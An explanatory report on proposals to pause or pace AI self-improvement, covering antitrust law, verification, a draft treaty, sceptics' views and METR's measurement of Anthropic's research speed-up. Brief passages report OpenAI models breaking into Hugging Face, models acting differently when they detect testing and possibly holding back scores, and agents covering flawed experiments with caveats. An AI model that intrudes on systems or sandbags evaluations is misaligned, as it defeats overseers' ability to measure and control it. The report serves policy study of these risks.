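| Mutual auditor | Each lab's separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Easier to defend, but one lab's failure still restricts another's output |
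| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

### Why an agreement might be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

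Safety may not justify a joint halt under antitrust law. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Courts have been more lenient where a product could not exist without some cooperation, as with the rules of a sports league, and Felstead suggests that labs with an independent auditor might argue by analogy. The analogy is strained, since the labs already sell their models without any such agreement. A better argument is that most of the people at risk are not the labs' customers, so competition for customers can't protect them.

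Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement. A company that lost could owe three times the damages, and even winning might take years. Just Security reports that labs' in-house lawyers already hesitate to let researchers contact their counterparts about security problems.

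On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the executives' statements of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by its own choice.

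The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar public statements made on the same day may not be enough. Courts have held that competitors who only watch and match one another have not conspired. But the suit could discourage the labs from turning vague support into definite terms, because those would make the next suit easier to win.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and that Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The two positions are compatible if the companies start by sharing test methods and reporting incidents, which carry far less legal risk than a binding promise to stop together.

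Felstead proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies began a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors in February 2026. Such guidance would help but would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. A statute that required labs to stop at a stated threshold would largely remove the antitrust risk, though Felstead considers this the least likely solution in the near term. He opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

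On September 3, five state lawmakers nonetheless called on the labs to begin negotiating a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with one another immediately, and to let third parties verify it, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The framework closely resembles the pausing agreement in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which is the version with the greatest legal risk, and the lawmakers' statement does not protect the labs from a federal suit.

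### Moving resources instead of leaving them idle

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, took the July statement as the starting point for a narrower proposal. It found "pacing" too vague to guide policy and suggested a two-part definition. The first part is to identify, through careful analysis, which automated research activities could pose severe risks, and to set a threshold for each. In the second, the government would encourage any lab that crossed a threshold to move computing power and staff away from that activity. The lab could use them to serve customers and build applications with existing models, or for research that makes further automation safer. That research includes work on the models themselves and on defences for society, such as better protection against hacking and disease.

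Suppose a lab's agents use 30,000 chips to search for better training methods, and this work crosses the threshold. The lab might then move 20,000 of those chips to answering customers' requests and 10,000 to studying whether its agents can be trusted. It would keep earning money from all its existing products, so it would lose less than under a complete halt, which makes agreement easier and cheating less tempting.

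The institute has not set the thresholds, and it leaves open whether they should depend on the speed of research or on the capability researchers are pursuing. It also accepts that AI might still improve much faster than today under its plan, so the plan offers little to someone who believes current progress is already too fast. Moving the resources also makes cheating harder to detect, because an inspector can see whether chips are switched off but must understand an experiment to know whether it serves safety or capability. Some experiments serve both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher.

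### What rivals would have to verify

Anthropic distinguishes between detecting a violation and verifying compliance, a higher standard that requires being able to confirm that a rival isn't cheating. In a joint halt, each lab would need to know that the others had stopped the named activity and reported their test results honestly. It would also need to know that they had not moved the work elsewhere, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra in August and other models took up most of the freed computing power.

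Labs can already check on each other to a limited extent. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, which showed that competitors can cooperate on testing. But the models they tested were already public, and such an exchange would reveal nothing about a secret training run or about agents working inside a lab.

Outsiders with access to a company's records and staff could learn more without any new technology. Amodei's November essay calls for such evaluators. It also calls for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But even an honest inspector with good access may draw the wrong conclusions from a lab's records, because the lab can fail to notice what its agents are doing. Hugging Face detected the July break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in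 to its own tests.

To check that other states are keeping to a halt, governments would first have to find the chips used for AI. Advanced training takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so governments can track new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a long halt, argue that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Remote methods of checking what a chip is doing are at an early stage, and owners could probably evade them. The Institute for Progress wants government and industry to build prototypes, test them on real hardware and construct one "fully verifiable data center". These are sensible first steps, but the technology is still far from able to support a treaty.

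### One draft of an international agreement

Scher and colleagues have written the text of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks, until it could be done safely. The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
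|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Under these limits, nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using existing models.

The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly, but would struggle to train a prohibited model.

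Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in just over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training. Governments would check compliance through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with the relevant researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

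The restrictions could last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include years of success in alignment research, wide agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. If a country openly broke the rules, the others could respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with stronger measures to disrupt its work.

The draft, published in November 2025, would have monitors begin by distinguishing chips that train new models from chips that run existing ones. By late 2026 this is an important weakness. An agent that designs experiments or writes better training code is an existing model, so the chips running it would appear to be in permitted use. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before models could substantially automate AI research. They acknowledge that after that point governments must also control how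 people use such models, which would require more intrusive inspection. Agents at the leading labs already do directed research, so a treaty negotiated now would probably need these controls from the start.

### Whether China would stop

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Berkowitz found no sign that Chinese developers were having second thoughts like those American executives had voiced that month.

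Amodei accepts much of this objection. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them and create a serious national security risk. American labs could still halt together within that limit. If the lead is six months, they could stop for two and remain four months ahead, provided that Chinese progress did not speed up. The Institute for Progress would widen the lead by tightening controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and by protecting American models from theft and distillation. But nobody knows the exact size of the lead, and a mistake would do the most harm to a country that had planned to use nearly all of it.

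Others reply that China might agree to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that an uncontrollable superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it, so Chinese leaders who understood the danger would have their own reasons to prevent it. This argument answers Bessent only if both governments believe the danger is real. A government that expects to keep control of its systems will see a rival's halt as an opportunity. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

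A smaller bargain might be possible sooner. The Institute for Progress recommends using existing talks between the two governments to write guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, so such a limit would be easier to check than a ban on particular experiments. But it would not restrict the chips already in use, and agents could keep using those to search for better algorithms.

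## The case against waiting for a threshold, from those who would not halt and those who would halt now

Supporters of halting thresholds assume that AI could speed up its own development dangerously, and that labs can safely keep working until there is evidence that it has. Some critics doubt that faster research inside the labs is the main danger, and would rather prepare society for powerful AI than plan to halt its development. Others think the danger is so great that the work should stop now.

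### Why faster research might not mean faster change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

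Kapoor and his co-authors accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences. They think the most neglected of these is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker uses a new model or an old one.

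Slow adoption offers little protection against an accident inside a lab, though. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did not need a hospital or ministry to adopt them first, and neither would an agent that corrupted the training of its successors.

### What agents still do badly

The same researchers doubt that AI is close to automating research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

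The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second model, running in different software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one question.

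Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The main agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the newer Opus 5.5 on eight research problems. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores kept improving at the slower pace of earlier years.

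Sherburn's models did not choose their own problems, and other tests suggest that they would have been worse at choosing problems than at working on them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

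In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such weaknesses could hold back everything else. If AI made half of the work 100 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would run 1.98 times as fast, just short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Reaching OpenAI's factor of five would take the same speed-up in about 81% of the work. A bottleneck could therefore prevent runaway progress and still let a lab reach or approach its threshold.

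### Which "self" a rule would cover

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He argues that models have improved at coding and mathematics largely because labs train them on problems with checkable answers, so it doesn't follow that they are improving in the other ways that redesigning themselves would require. He compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Without new ideas from outside, copies of the same model would repeat one another until only noise remained.

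The survey by Chen and colleagues supports part of this. Self-improvement has worked best where something reliable, such as a proof checker, checks the result, and worst where a model evaluates its own output. But research at the leading labs also draws on experimental results that the model did not generate, and people still choose most of the problems. Salvaggio's comparison therefore fits a future system working unaided better than it fits today's human-directed research.

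His question does point to a possible gap in a stopping rule. If a rule applied only when a lab trained a new model, agents could still make an existing model considerably more capable by rewriting the tools, instructions and stored notes it works with. A rule would have to cover all of these along with the model, or apply to the research activity itself.

### Whether computing power would slow the loop

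Economists have two main reasons to think AI self-improvement might fizzle out. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more effort. And even a vast number of AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far research labour can replace computing power. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which a lab raises its computing per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, for instance through more careful choice of experiments, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips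 eventually limits how fast research can go.

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace computing, so runaway progress is possible if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0 | Extra labour achieves almost nothing without more computing |

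The same data support opposite conclusions depending on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model, which is not clear from the data. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was a third of training computing at every lab in every year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, leaving out the computing needed for experiments. AI would have to take over more research tasks, because the tasks left to humans would slow down the rest. It would also have to do more work per chip, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress has a "return", the number of times it doubles when the total research done doubles. Progress can keep accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

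Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. A return of 1.07 would accelerate progress only gently, with each doubling of total research raising the growth rate by about 5% in the long run.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a condition that both sides could monitor. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A 15% increase in research effort would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add roughly one more point and start the cycle again.

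Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point, well short of the required 15%. But the 15% figure assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and his co-authors also cite an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and the other figures unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, though. If AI only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is too little under either estimate.

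In *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect that any such acceleration would eventually level off because of obstacles, but they don't know when. This would offer little reassurance if it happened only after AI had far surpassed its developers.

### Who would control the strongest models

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) objects to slowing self-improvement and wants to open it up to as many people as possible. He argues that if a leading lab wants a slowdown, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He accuses Anthropic of doing the reverse, which he says would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

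The frontier would still move under Howard's rule, although he claims it would stay still "by definition". The second-best lab could use the leader's model to build a better one, and the ban would then apply to that lab instead. His proposal would spread power more widely but might not slow research.

Many researchers share his worry about power. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The concerns they raised most often were concentrated power and progress accelerating out of public view. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, 10 expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and four expected labs to release them publicly. The researchers disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response, but almost all favoured more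 transparency.

A halt could make this problem worse if it stopped only public releases, because the lab could keep using its strongest model while outsiders had nothing comparable. A halt to internal use would not give the lab that advantage.

### What a conditional rule costs if the sceptics are right

If self-improvement does stall, a well-chosen halting threshold will rarely or never require a halt. This is the best reply to the sceptics, because they can support the rule without accepting the forecast behind it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast it will get there. Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns speed, and a threshold lets work continue as long as progress is slow.

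The rule could still cause false alarms if the measurement were poor, and governments might neglect resilience if they relied on a halt. But Kapoor and his co-authors already want to measure progress towards self-improvement to get early warnings, and much of that monitoring would also serve the rule.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers. If the papers' original authors began to accept most of the agents' work across many subjects, the sceptics would lose some of their best evidence. Progress that kept accelerating at a lab with a fixed supply of chips and staff would be even harder for them to explain. Clear evidence of slow efficiency gains would instead weaken the supporters' case, because it would make a halting threshold much less urgent. In Tadepalli's simulations, runaway progress never occurred when the rate of efficiency improvement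 was in the bottom fifth, but it occurred 85% of the time when the rate was in the top fifth.

### The case for stopping now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty on superintelligence, thinks waiting is too dangerous. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), its staff argue that AI will surpass human ability, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. If researchers build one with anything like current methods, they write, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The draft treaty's limits would stop frontier training immediately.

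One objection to a threshold is that it gives labs permission to do everything below it. Until OpenAI reaches its Critical level, for example, it can keep working towards an automated researcher. That is dangerous if nobody knows where the real limit lies. If a threshold has a 90% chance of being low enough to prevent a disaster, a lab that works right up to it and halts on time still runs a 10% risk of one.

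A lab could also pass the threshold between two tests. Bensinger and his co-authors point out that within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. A lab that tested for danger every six months would have tested only once or twice during that change. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving warns in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the answers will come too late. He estimates a chance of about 50% that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

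A later halt would also be harder to enforce, because better algorithms would let a lab do the same training with fewer chips. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, the range Genewein and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 50 to 370 in three years, and inspectors would have a much harder time finding them. By then, more companies would depend on the newest models, and AI agents would be doing more of the research that a halt would have to stop.

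Although a halt may become harder to enforce over time, waiting may have made one easier to agree on. The labs did not pause when asked to in 2023, but by late 2026 many of their leaders supported pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of their own work.

Supporters of conditional rules can reply that labs are already allowed to continue, so a threshold that eventually stops them is stricter than no threshold. That reply holds only if an immediate stop isn't achievable, because otherwise the threshold might replace something safer. Karnofsky makes the better argument that a conditional rule can win support from people who disagree about when the danger will come. An immediate stop requires those people, and rival countries, to agree that the danger is already here. Stopping now would also delay useful work for years if the danger is decades away.

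Even an immediate stop needs a restart condition, unless it is meant to be permanent. MIRI objects to building superintelligence with today's understanding, so better understanding should change its view. Strong evidence of such understanding would be methods that let independent teams reliably find dangerous goals in models, including goals that arose by accident, and that kept working as the models became more capable. Supporters of thresholds would have to reconsider if labs crossed their own halting thresholds and continued development.

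## Can the speed-up be measured well enough to trigger a halt?

A halting threshold for self-improvement works only if somebody can tell when a lab has crossed it. METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the most thorough attempt so far to measure such a speed-up. It estimated the company's acceleration factor at about 2, the value in Anthropic's own policy, so small choices about how to measure the speed-up mattered a great deal.

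### What METR did at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to run those models itself.

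METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

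Most of the speed-up seems to have come from AI that helps people rather than replaces them. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to code, but now tried far more ideas. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

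METR does not seem to have simply found what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

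### From test scores to an acceleration factor

The part of the evidence that METR could publish rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to put models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

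expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the results at once. A model gets a high *C* by doing well on tests that most other models fail.

METR calculated an acceleration factor by plotting each model's capability against its date, fitting one line to the models up to October 2025 and another to those since, and dividing the second slope by the first. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) reads the recent slope on METR's graph as about 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's factor of 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

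Different choices give noticeably different answers:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's calculation from a leading indicator in Anthropic's private risk report | 1.97 |
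| dprkay's fit, with a one-off jump in spring 2026 as well as a steeper slope | 1.63 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR varied the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and more scores of the same kind will not settle which is right. The choice affects how steep the recent slope is, because a model that begins to solve the hardest tasks has made a large advance if they are much harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only a little harder.

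Still, the main interval excludes a factor of 1, so chance errors in the scores are unlikely to explain the steeper slope on their own. Every estimate in the table is far below 5, the factor in OpenAI's threshold. From this measurement, Anthropic could have been quite confident that it had not reached a fivefold speed-up, but it could not have determined whether it had passed a twofold one.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

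On August 14, before METR had finished its work, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that this was relative to the speed of the work without AI.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

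METR's criticism is fair. An estimate of 1.97 with an error of several tenths is no evidence that the true value is below 2. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate but sounded more confident than the private text.

In its November 5 review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold", the doubling of AI progress that Anthropic's policy calls "dramatic acceleration". These judgements are compatible because a lab should cross a warning threshold well before its research becomes catastrophically dangerous.

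Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, writing that "it looks like" the threshold "has already been crossed". Her statement concerned October and METR's review July, so three more months of acceleration may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the offering as possibly the largest initial public offering ever. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently" meet the threshold. According to Zinner, the company told them on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The declaration led to the extra security work and external review described in Anthropic's policy, but not to a halt.

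Anthropic's policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company could declare the threshold met without deciding whether the factor in October was 1.9 or 2.1. This is sensible for a warning, since waiting for certainty would defeat its purpose. But if crossing the threshold required a halt, the same flexibility would let a lab choose the forecast that suited it.

The dispute also took a long time to resolve. METR published its judgement about the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date. If the threshold had required a halt and Anthropic had waited for an outside finding, it would have halted 16 weeks late. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, it would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven months.

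### Which past to compare with

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow in part of that period, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic's policy guards against this by also comparing progress with the fastest run of at least three model generations built without much help from AI. If Claude had gained 20 points a year in its fastest run, instead of the average 15, the recent slope of 29 would give a factor of 1.45.

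The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is only a correction. Or other labs may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide to real ability. The published scores can't show which explanation is right, so a lab that uses Anthropic's threshold can't tell from them whether it is close to the threshold or still well short.

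There is also no clear period in which AI progress was steady. Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated by fitting several curves to historical data and checking how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. This check is a good safeguard because a flexible curve can match past data without predicting new results. Three of the four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration.

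Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024, six months into METR's baseline, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. The baseline therefore averages periods before and after the new technique. People invented the technique, so a rule that reacted to any acceleration would have raised a false alarm about self-improvement.

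### A steeper slope or a single jump

Suppose a lab normally gains 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 10 more. The lab gains 25 points that year, an apparent acceleration factor of 1.7, but returns to 15 the year after. A single jump is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. If it were, we would expect a lasting rise in the rate of progress.

Anthropic may have had such a jump when it introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, in spring 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably have seen just a step up with Mythos. The scores of unreleased models continued along the steeper line, which made that explanation much harder to defend. Those scores also raised the estimated factor to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

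Any outsider who monitors a stopping rule will face the same problem, because a model may already be speeding up research inside the lab while the public record still ends with its predecessor. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date it became available to most employees. That is the right date for a stopping rule, since the model can start helping with its successor then, but nobody outside the lab can observe it.

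dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways, agrees that a jump alone does not fit. A jump combined with a moderate increase in slope fits well, however, and gives a factor of 1.63. It would also take time for researchers to learn to use a better model, and for their improvements to appear in a trained successor. Allowing ten weeks for this after an early version of Mythos raises the factor to 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the factor was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently.

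If that guess is right, the average over the year understates the current pace. A lab that measured over a shorter period would notice the change sooner, but there are so few models to count that one lucky result could determine the estimate. dprkay accepts that the pattern might be noise.

### Tests that models have outgrown

The formula behind the index shows why old tests stop being useful. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. An improvement that raises its score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. If a few questions have wrong answers in the marking key, as often happens, the rise from 95% to 98% could be invisible.

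Saturation of this kind can hide an acceleration just as it begins to matter. A security writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by the summer, and that the company kept its "low" risk rating with less confidence. The LessWrong user wunan had already pointed out that all the AI research tests in an earlier Anthropic system card were close to saturation, so they provided little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

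Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reached a similar conclusion two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They tested public models and found that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Harder tests are the obvious answer, but someone has to establish how hard the new tasks are, usually by paying skilled people to attempt them. That is slow and expensive for tasks that take weeks. Researchers also tend to write new tests when models master the old ones, and labs train models to do well on the tests that people watch. dprkay suspects that this back-and-forth might push scores towards a straight-line trend, whatever the shape of the underlying progress.

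A model that recognises a test could deliberately distort the measurement. Pistillo and colleagues reported that models increasingly notice when people are testing them and behave differently. If Anthropic's newest models had held back 5 points, a true yearly gain of 29 points would have looked like 24, and the factor would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.6. Nobody has shown that this happened. METR's access to internal training data offers some protection, because a model has less opportunity to manipulate measurements a lab takes during training than its answers to a test.

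### How much of the speed-up AI caused

A lab might improve its models faster because it hired more people, bought more chips or had a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. METR calls that figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

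The share of the increase that is due to AI matters more than it seems to. If Claude used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 29, the increase is 14 points. If AI is responsible for 80% of that increase, or about 11 points, the lab would gain about 18 points a year without AI. AI has then multiplied the pace of progress by 29/18, or about 1.6.

That matters because Anthropic's policy calls for comparing current progress both with past progress and with the progress Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. On these figures, the second comparison gives a speed-up of only 1.6 times. If AI's share stayed at 80%, Claude would have to gain about 40 points a year, 2.7 times the old pace, before AI had doubled the speed of progress. Cotra's reading is therefore easier to defend on the first comparison than on the second, unless the redacted evidence pointed to a faster pace.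 AI was already helping researchers somewhat in 2024 and 2025, so the pace without it would have been lower than these figures assume, which favours her reading.

Hiring is the most obvious rival explanation. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, one named hiring as probably the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. That growth could explain a faster pace only if it was quicker than before, or if the new researchers were unusually good. Another researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

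A lab could learn more from an experiment. It can't run a copy of itself without AI, but it could randomly assign some projects to teams with the newest model and others to teams with an older one. Teams could not be allowed to choose which projects to do with the older model, because people hold back the tasks they would most hate to do without AI. Even an unbiased result would show the effect on a project, not on the development of the next model. A lab in a race would also be reluctant to slow down half its researchers.

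### Asking the staff

Labs often ask their employees how much faster AI makes them. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times for their own work. METR treated this estimate as very loose evidence.

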